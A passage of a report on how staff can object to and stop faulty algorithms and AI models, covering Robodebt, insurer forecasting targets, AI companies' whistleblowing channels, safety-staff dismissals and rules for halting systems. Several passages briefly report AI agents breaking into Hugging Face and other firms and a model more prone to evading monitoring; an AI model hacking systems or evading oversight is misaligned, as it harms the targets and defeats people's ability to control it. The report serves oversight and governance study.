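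Each of these corrections helped the person who received it, but they also kept the question of whether averaging was lawful from reaching anyone who could settle it for everybody. Under the counterfactual test, a person's debt could depend on the reasons they gave a tribunal, but the rule that produced the debt did not.

The government finally changed the rule on advice from the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, whom Human Services had consulted during the Masterton case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, five years after the first written objections. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

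The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Under two of them, the benefits agency would consult front-line staff about new programmes and review and answer their feedback. These are sensible, but they probably would not have stopped Robodebt by themselves, because senior officials already knew the main objection and more feedback would mostly have repeated it. Other recommendations more directly address what went wrong. Any legal advice about whether a proposal needs new legislation would have to accompany the proposal to cabinet. Officials would have to finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and the agency would need a system for identifying tribunal decisions with wider consequences.

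The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. In its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), the Australian Government also promised to consider staff feedback when designing policies. The royal commissioner cautioned that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day, because ministers and senior officials set the culture.

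### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

Staff may also learn that overriding a tool will count against them. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, built an algorithm called nH Predict, which forecasts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and his account draws on earlier reporting by the health news site STAT.

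If the forecast is 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target makes more sense as an average over many patients, but it still leaves little room for judgement. A case manager with 40 patients and an average forecast of 20 days could approve eight extra days in total. One patient with a badly healing fracture might use them all, and the case manager could then extend another stay only by shortening someone else's.

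UnitedHealth has said that the lawsuit against it has no merit, and that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not decide what the company covers. That may accurately describe the formal rules, but the forecast's official status as advice hardly matters if staff can be disciplined for departing from it.

Such a target also makes overrides unreliable as evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. At Mayo, overrides showed which alerts needed attention. A company that penalizes staff for departing from a forecast will rarely see them do so, and may conclude that its algorithm is accurate. If it then adds those shortened stays to the algorithm's training data, future forecasts will look even better supported.

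The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, is among those suing UnitedHealth. Potter writes that the company stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs filed the case in November 2023, and it has survived a major legal challenge. Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* that a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over documents about nH Predict. The documents could help show how often case managers asked for longer stays and what happened when they did.

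The lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. The error rate among all denials could be much lower than the 90% many people have cited, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The number of appeals matters more here. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, as the complaint also alleges, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if just one denial in ten was wrong, appeals would correct fewer than 2% of the mistakes.

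Figures for private Medicare plans as a whole are less extreme. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 1,000 reversals. But if insurers treat each reversal as a single case, as Human Services did, the next patient with the same condition will get the same denial.

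### Turning override records into a channel

Overrides are usually too scattered for anyone to notice a pattern without looking for one. Suppose that one in ten of the hotline's scores between 11 and 15 was too low. At the rates De-Arteaga and colleagues found, screeners would investigate 33% of all cases in that range instead of 30%, and nobody would find that unusual. But an analyst could look separately at the families for whom the tool had counted no previous reports. If that group contained 20 families, all with scores that were too low, screeners would investigate about 12 of them instead of the expected six. Chance alone would produce a result that high in only about one in 200 such groups.

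An analyst who compared several hundred groups would therefore find one or two such gaps by chance. A gap is a reason to open the files and ask the screeners what they saw, as Mayo did with its clinical staff. The gap alone can't show whether the screeners or the tool were right, and the example of the car-parts merchants shows that it could be the tool.

Staff can make this work easier by giving a reason, but at the Saudi hospitals, asking for one after every click produced mostly uninformative answers. An organization could ask only about overrides that matter, such as those that move a patient a long way up the list, and offer a choice of reasons that distinguishes an unusual case from a faulty tool. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, describes a proposal to make nurses state the medical purpose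 of each override. Administrators could then see why nurses were bypassing the usual checks and fix technical causes.

The organization also needs to examine some of the cases in which staff accepted the tool's output, because staff who are rushed, new, or afraid of being disciplined will accept outputs that a more confident colleague would reject. Someone who hasn't seen the tool's answers could review a random sample of accepted cases, and the organization could then compare the reviewer's answers with the tool's.

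If the software in the hospital with the faulty ranking logged every patient the ward doctor moved up the list, the data analyst could sort them by medical condition, find that most were on dialysis, and tell the chief medical officer. After a repair, the doctor should no longer need to move these patients, so a fall in her overrides would suggest that the repair had worked. But overrides could also fall because she had given up, or because a colleague who didn't know about the problem had taken over the ward, so the analyst would have to ask why they fell.

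## What channels do AI companies give their staff, and what happened when staff used them?

Nurses and call screeners usually work for the deployer, so they often depend on another company to correct the model they use. Staff at the company that developed the model can get it corrected more easily, because the people who can change it are their colleagues. They can probably settle most concerns in ordinary meetings. A written channel matters when someone is overruled in a meeting but still thinks the model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about their channels. Both let staff report a concern, but neither company's policy gives an ordinary employee the authority to stop a release.

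### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that describes how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. In December 2025 it published separate rules for reporting breaches of that policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, outlines them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The rules apply to employees and board members, and seem to include research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models. People can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a hotline provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer's behaviour.

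The officer knows the policy well enough to judge a report, which many compliance departments could not do. But the officer also oversees how the company applies the policy, so a report may criticize a decision that the officer made or approved. Anthropic considers staff who report a breach internally to be legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI still wanted to clarify the legal basis. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the reporting rules through internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, no other leading AI company had publicly promised this.

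Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company revised the rules in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help people who are unsure what they have seen. Such uncertainty was one reason anaesthetists gave for staying silent in the simulator trial. For other concerns, Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) describes an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

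The anonymous line is for reporting breaches of Anthropic's policy, so staff can use it to raise only the reasons that Anthropic has already written into that policy. Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the evaluations. Three days hardly matter and the explanation is sensible, but after the change, an employee who thought three months was already too long could not have used the line to object to a six-month interval.

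Other disagreements are about a judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a level of AI research ability that would trigger further requirements. It admitted that ruling out this level with confidence was becoming hard and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage despite its determination. A researcher who thought the model had reached that level could argue that the company was mistaken, but would struggle to show that it had broken its policy.

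### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI (2024) published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that discouraged staff from speaking out. The Information, a technology news site, reports that departing employees had to sign a promise not to disparage the company in order to keep equity they had already earned. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the 2024 policy as vague and noted that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

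In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced it with a 13-page policy covering employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Staff can report misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, to their manager, several departments, or an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and then assigns it to a team without a conflict of interest. Investigators collect documents, interview people, and decide whether anyone broke the law or company policy. The person who reported normally gets an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may check on the person again 30 to 45 days later.

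OpenAI staff can also report an "AI safety concern", meaning any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule, so this channel covers much more than Anthropic's line for breaches. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss such concerns in their normal work first, but they can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that suitable people are already dealing with the decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

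According to the policy, this review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure. An employee who reports a dangerous model therefore doesn't get the investigation or the date for an update that someone reporting a colleague's fraud would get, unless the danger also involves a broken law or an intentional breach of company policy.

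One reason to treat the two differently is that investigators can find out whether someone took money, but how dangerous a model is depends on technical judgement that Compliance may not have. The review would also have solved the hospital's problem, because the chief medical officer did not know about it. It would help an employee much less if executives already knew about a danger and accepted it. Compliance could then correctly find that the right people had the right information, and the model would stay as it was.

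OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Its policy also lets staff report to an outside authority without telling the company first. The examples it gives are all public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress. OpenAI (2026) adds in its announcement that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

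AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. AIWI had compared the 2024 version with the EU's whistleblower directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and made 13 recommendations. It found that the 2026 version significantly or partially addressed eight of them. The policy still has no appeal for staff who disagree with the outcome, and it does not commit OpenAI to publishing any data on how often people use the channel. AIWI also thought it unclear how independent Compliance is from executives. The policy omits some things California's SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, although OpenAI may provide these anyway.

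AIWI advises staff at any AI company to see a lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally, partly because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so they would make up most of these cases even if doing so added no risk. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, the share AIWI gives for successful SEC cases, they would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others. If 95% did, they would have been no more likely to suffer it. Successful SEC cases are a small and unusual sample, so the true share could be either. AIWI's advice is still reasonable, because a company cannot punish someone for a confidential report it does not know about.

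### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors deciding on safety and security must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's power is strong on paper, but an employee's concern reaches it only if Compliance passes it on, and AIWI found no route in the policy for appealing to the committee directly. The policy also doesn't pause a release while Compliance reviews a concern, so the model could be released before the review ends.

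At Anthropic, executives must explain their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, requires regular Risk Reports that discuss whether to continue developing and deploying models. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and Anthropic must get the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. Anthropic also clarified that month that it may pause development when it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. The clarification confirms a power that the company's leaders hold and gives staff no new power.

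A good argument against letting every employee stop a release is that mistaken stops would be common. If 1,000 people each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of mistakenly stopping a safe model, at least one would do so 63% of the time. A company could instead choose something weaker, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence. A safety researcher could then delay a release until someone with authority had answered the objection in writing.

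### How the companies compare

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It grouped the criteria into five categories and averaged the category scores. The table gives the results for the five American companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
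| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little, because a single criterion could change it. Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy accessible because it had not yet published one. Full marks on that criterion would have raised its average to 5.0 and moved it from third place to first. The gap between these three companies and the other two is too large for any single criterion to close.

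The low scores for investigation and governance are more informative. Of the five steps from noticing a fault to changing the system, channels and protection from retaliation mainly help with speaking up. Good investigation helps the company judge a concern correctly, and the leading companies scored between 1 and 3 for it. All eight companies scored 0 for letting staff appeal and for measuring whether their reporting system works. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies of 2026 would probably score somewhat higher. But these scores are for policies, so a company could score well and still ignore everything its staff reported.

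The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies and published the answers from xAI and OpenAI. Judging by its answers, xAI's channel is weak. The human resources department runs it and needs management's approval to start an investigation, so management could block an investigation into its own decisions. The department has no special access to technical experts, and the policy protects only current employees and does not provide for anonymous reports. However, xAI said its policy covers misleading statements to regulators about what its AI can do, while OpenAI did not say this about its own policy. OpenAI said its investigators could act independently, even against senior managers, and hire outside experts without approval. But when asked how the investigators got technical expertise, it mentioned only experts inside the company.

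Less is known about the other companies. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published their policies only in fragments or not at all. So Google's high score was for a policy that outsiders could not fully read. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies. The institute did not score Microsoft, and AIWI did not list it either. One company, which AIWI declined to name, responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

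Asking staff would show more than reading policies. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Coventry University's ethics board has approved it. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, and how their company evaluates concerns. The survey also includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to report the results without comparing companies, and respondents don't have to say where they work, so the survey could reveal common obstacles but not which company's channel works best. People with bad experiences may also be more likely to respond, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's survey of dissenters.

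### The letter on pacing

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow that progress deliberately. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted more than 1,100 signatures as of July 28, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and the total later reached 1,171.

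Leaders of the companies also signed, so this was not a mass protest against them. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Jared Kaplan, the officer who received reports of breaches at Anthropic; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; and the chief scientist of Meta AI. By August 19, OpenAI's safety page featured a post on pacing model development, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies.

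These people wanted the whole industry to be able to slow down, and no internal channel could have achieved that, because it leads at most to the top of one company. They argued that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the letter that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. If he is right, OpenAI would carry on even if an engineer convinced every one of its executives. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. An executive also gives up less by signing a letter that asks for tools to slow the whole industry than by delaying the company's next model, so the signatures are weak evidence of how these leaders would respond to an objection from their own staff.

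### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had also opened its records of the incident to outside researchers from Redwood Research and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was the researchers' technical contact. Wang was a programme manager who, according to the three dismissed staff, had coined the term "pacing".

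A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about how well people could monitor Astra, OpenAI's latest model, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He said this implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he had never done. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and had later asked the IT department to revoke it, but the department had not removed it. Balesni believed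 OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to keep advanced models easy to monitor, continue working with outside evaluators, and protect open discussion.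 The leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled, and METR declined to comment to NPR. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had good grounds. Both accounts could also be partly true, because someone can break a rule and be punished more harshly for being outspoken. To apply the counterfactual test for a channel, one would check whether OpenAI also dismissed any colleagues who handled similar information in the same way for a commercial partner. The company's disciplinary records might show this, but the public statements do not.

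The dispute also exposes a gap in OpenAI's January 2026 policy, which protects people who report to outside authorities but does not include private evaluators such as METR in its examples of those authorities. The policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct, so a researcher whose job is to brief METR has to know exactly what the company has authorized. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. To reassure its remaining staff, OpenAI could publish the rules for talking to evaluators without discussing the three individuals.

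The three warned that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it themselves. No published survey measures the size of this effect.

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in 2024, before it published its first policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, said in an interview that after a serious security incident he had sent the board a memo on protecting the company's models from espionage. He said human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes the interview, which gives only Aschenbrenner's side. If his account is accurate, the warning would have discouraged colleagues from going directly to the board, which has the most authority to act on such a concern.

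### Resignation and embedded evaluators

Staff who cannot persuade their company can resign. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and publicly warned about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the decision and that the resignation drew lawmakers' attention. But when such a person leaves, the company loses someone likely to notice its next mistake, and the former employee still cannot freely reveal its trade secrets.

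On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR describes this as a response to that summer's safety concerns, including the break-ins and the resignation. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face incident had called their investigation "brief", and many people in AI safety wanted evaluators to have longer access.

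*An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The three former employees had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but that did not happen.

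Staff can take concerns to an embedded evaluator, who understands the models, may already see confidential material, and does not work for their manager. California's Attorney General is also independent of the manager but lacks the other two advantages. Staff could tell the evaluator about a danger that breaks no law, without sending documents outside the company. But they need to know which subjects they may discuss and whether the company protects those conversations as it protects a report to a regulator, particularly at OpenAI after the dismissals.

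METR has less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank, because examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. If METR's evaluators find something serious, they can tell the company and publish what the agreement allows. That might persuade the board, customers or a regulator, but the evaluators cannot change the model themselves. A delay in publication matters most just before a release, because people might start using the model before the public learns about a danger.

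### Have staff concerns changed a model or its release?

AIWI reviewed six AI whistleblower cases in which the person's name is public. All six people tried internal channels first and later went outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. In one case, the company kept its product on the market but updated some of the safety features, which is the closest of these examples to a change in a model. In another, Google executives blocked a research paper by Timnit Gebru that her manager had approved, and the company pushed her out. AIWI says the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit, which is a change to the organization rather than to a particular model.

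The six-out-of-six result may overstate how often complaints lead to change, because these six people's complaints became well known and a company under public pressure has more reason to change something. The cases also suggest that the internal channels were not enough, since all six people went on to use other routes. The updated safety features are uncertain evidence that the complaints had an effect, because companies regularly update their products anyway.

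OpenAI's release of Astra shows how hard it is to judge a release from outside. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that the company had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring. He asked why OpenAI had released the model weeks after its agents were caught hacking other firms. OpenAI employed people, including Balesni, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and released Astra anyway. Some of them may have objected and lost the argument, or they may have thought the remaining safeguards were good enough.

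*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" until there was independent oversight. By then OpenAI had faced the break-ins, METR's report, questions from Congress, the pacing letter and the dispute over the dismissals. Staff may have influenced the pause, but it came after so many other pressures that the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

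The public record therefore contains one product whose safety features changed after an employee complained, and several decisions that staff might have influenced. It does not show that a report through Anthropic's or OpenAI's written channel ever changed a model or delayed its release. This is only weak evidence that the channels fail, because successful reports would rarely become public. If staff raised 100 sound concerns and managers quietly acted on 95, outsiders might hear only about the other five.

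The companies could answer much of this from their own records. AIWI says that Anthropic has informally shared some information on the use of its channel as part of a review with METR, and AIWI wants companies to publish such figures regularly. Besides the number of reports, a company would have to publish how many safety concerns led it to retrain a model, add a safeguard or postpone a release, and how many it rejected, since it can receive many reports and act on none.

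## How could an organization that uses AI build channels and test them?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves who can stop a model. In some other fields, the law requires organizations to be able to stop their automated systems or protects staff who overrule them. A hospital can borrow from these laws when it designs its own channels, but most of the laws give the power to the organization, which chooses the members who can use it.

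### Stopping a trading algorithm

When Knight Capital's router went wrong in 2012, the firm had no procedure for halting it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) now requires investment firms in the EU that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their orders still waiting on an exchange. The rule has applied since January 3, 2018, according to *Article 12 Kill functionality* in the legal database Better Regulation. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so they can cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

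Cancelling orders does not stop the program that sends them, so the regulation also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. An algorithm must also switch off automatically once it has carried out a strategy a set number of times, and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. That rule might have helped Knight the most, because its router made an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders.

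The regulation is less detailed about who can use the kill function. Compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able at all times to reach someone who does, and they need enough authority to challenge traders when trading becomes disorderly. But a firm could meet the access rule by giving a compliance officer the phone number of a manager, who could then refuse to act. The rules on testing are stricter. Firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year and periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

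### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will create similar powers for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and medicine. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Under that text, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, and can halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the authorities and the developer or distributor.

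The duty to suspend fits the dialysis problem well, but it falls on the hospital. Lawyers could dispute whether the hospital "has reason" to act when the nurse knows about the danger but the chief medical officer does not. The Act has no rule for how the nurse's observation should reach the chief medical officer, so the hospital has to arrange that itself.

These rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital's model would probably fall under the later date as a medical device. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared by then.

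Even after those dates, the rules will not cover a system already in use unless its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that bought its ranking model in 2027 might therefore never have to follow the rules for that model.

### Works councils and clinicians who overrule AI

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. This veto protects staff from surveillance but does not cover a model's accuracy for patients.

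The veto could still affect the hospital's channel, because a log that shows which doctor moved which patient up the list can also be used to monitor doctors. The council would probably have to approve the log, and it might agree only if the hospital promised not to use it to judge individuals. That promise would also make the log a more reliable record of disagreement.

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on clinical AI, AB 1979, and vetoed another, AB 2575, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). In an announcement reprinted in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the governor's office said the new laws let doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgement when AI tools inform a patient's care. The vetoed bill would have protected staff from retaliation for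 using that judgement.

The version of the bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) analysed in April would bar employers from retaliating against staff for overriding a tool, asking to override it, or following it. Staff could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Without protection for following the tool, a hospital might blame a nurse whichever choice she made. A later version, described in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), would also stop developers from avoiding liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the output. A federal bill from 2025 would similarly protect clinicians who override or challenge AI or report safety concerns about it, according to congress.wiki's summary, *Right to Override Act*.

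These bills would make it safer for the ward doctor to see her dialysis patients first, but they mainly protect overrides. The hospital would still need a way to get the model corrected.

### A worked design

The table shows one way the hospital could handle the nurse's concern. The time limits are examples, and a hospital with a faster or more dangerous system would need shorter ones.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
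|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the ranking for dialysis patients on one ward | Any nurse or doctor there | At once | The ranking continues |
| Decide whom to see first without the model | Kidney team, using its own written criteria | 30 minutes | Ward staff see dialysis patients first |
| Acknowledge the concern and look for similar cases | Data analyst on duty | 4 hours | The concern goes to the chief medical officer's deputy |
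| Correct, restrict or keep the model, with written reasons | Chief medical officer or deputy | 3 working days | The suspension extends to dialysis patients on every ward |
| Decide an appeal | Panel from outside the chief medical officer's staff | 10 working days | The suspension stays in place |
| Reply to the hospital's report | Developer | 5 working days | The hospital stops using the model for dialysis patients |

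The last column matters most because, as with Toyota's cord, a manager cannot defeat an objection by ignoring it. If no one answers, the suspension stays in place or expands, so anyone who wants the ranking back has a reason to respond.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a rule for a hypothetical US government project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Any member of the technical staff could halt a model's training through a designated contact. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Staff might have to justify the pause within an hour, and the project's board would have the final say. She expects this to limit the damage if someone uses a pause to sabotage the project.

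Under her rule, a pause would presumably end if nobody approved an extension. That makes sense when a pause halts an enormous project, but it would be a poor rule for one group of patients on one ward. If a nurse suspended the ranking at two on a Sunday morning, the suspension could expire before anyone senior was awake to extend it.

A broader suspension should still need a second clinician, because working without the model takes time. Suppose staff need three extra minutes per patient to decide whom to see first. Each round would then take an extra 36 minutes for 12 dialysis patients, or 20 hours for all 400 patients in the hospital. Suspending the whole ranking should therefore also need quick approval from the executive on call, much as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests.

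The kidney team should use its written criteria occasionally so that staff remember how. Going back to an earlier version of the model would be easier, but that version may have the same fault.

Suspending the ranking for dialysis patients also gives the hospital more time to decide. If the fault endangers three of them a month, there is roughly a 10% chance each day that it will endanger another. If the hospital left the ranking running, it would have to decide within a day to keep the total risk below 10%. With the ranking suspended for these patients, it can take three days to examine the evidence properly.

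### Refusals and appeals

If the chief medical officer decides to keep the ranking as it is, she can make her refusal useful by explaining what she examined, why the evidence did not persuade her, and what evidence would. She might write that she reviewed all 34 dialysis admissions since June, that late laboratory results explain two of the nurse's three cases, and that she will reopen the question if the model ranks another seriously ill dialysis patient too low before March. The analyst can then watch for such a case.

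A condition like this also shows whether a channel exists. The nurse can see what would have changed the decision. If the fourth case occurs and nothing happens, everyone can see that the chief medical officer did not mean what the condition said. Stating the condition also makes a rejected idea easier to revive.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes two kinds of dissent procedure. A reporting mechanism makes leaders aware of a disagreement but does little to oblige them to respond. A resolution mechanism is meant to produce consensus. She recommends resolution for her AI project, partly because agencies tend to use it for technical disputes. Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion process, which includes a three-person panel and a right of appeal.

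No procedure can guarantee consensus, partly because some technical disputes are also about priorities. The analyst can measure how often the model ranks dialysis patients too low. But correcting this might move other patients down the list, and measurement can't determine how much extra risk to them is acceptable. The hospital can promise to make a decision, explain it and allow an appeal, even if the nurse and the chief medical officer still disagree.

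The appeal panel could include a kidney specialist, a nurse from another ward and an analyst from another hospital. None of them should report to the chief medical officer or have helped to choose the model. The hospital's chief executive should decide the appeal after reading the panel's advice, because the appeal would add little if the chief medical officer could overrule the panel.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also protect dissenters from retaliation by letting them stay anonymous and having a surrogate represent them. In the hospital, a patient-safety officer could present the nurse's three cases to the panel and bring its questions back to her.

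A surrogate may not hide the nurse's identity for long, because the staff rota would show who had looked after all three patients. The officer could add similar cases from other wards, which would protect the nurse and strengthen the evidence. A surrogate also hides rank, so the panel has to judge the concern by its evidence rather than by whether a nurse or a senior doctor raised it.

### Reaching the developer

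The hospital can suspend the ranking, but only the developer can correct the model. The EU's trading rules address this problem by making a firm fully responsible for software it buys and requiring it to know enough about it to comply with the law. The AI Act makes it risky for a deployer to repair a system itself, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal obligations. If the hospital's analyst retrained the model, the hospital might have to document and certify it as a manufacturer would. It would be much simpler for the hospital to use the model only for patients who are not on dialysis.

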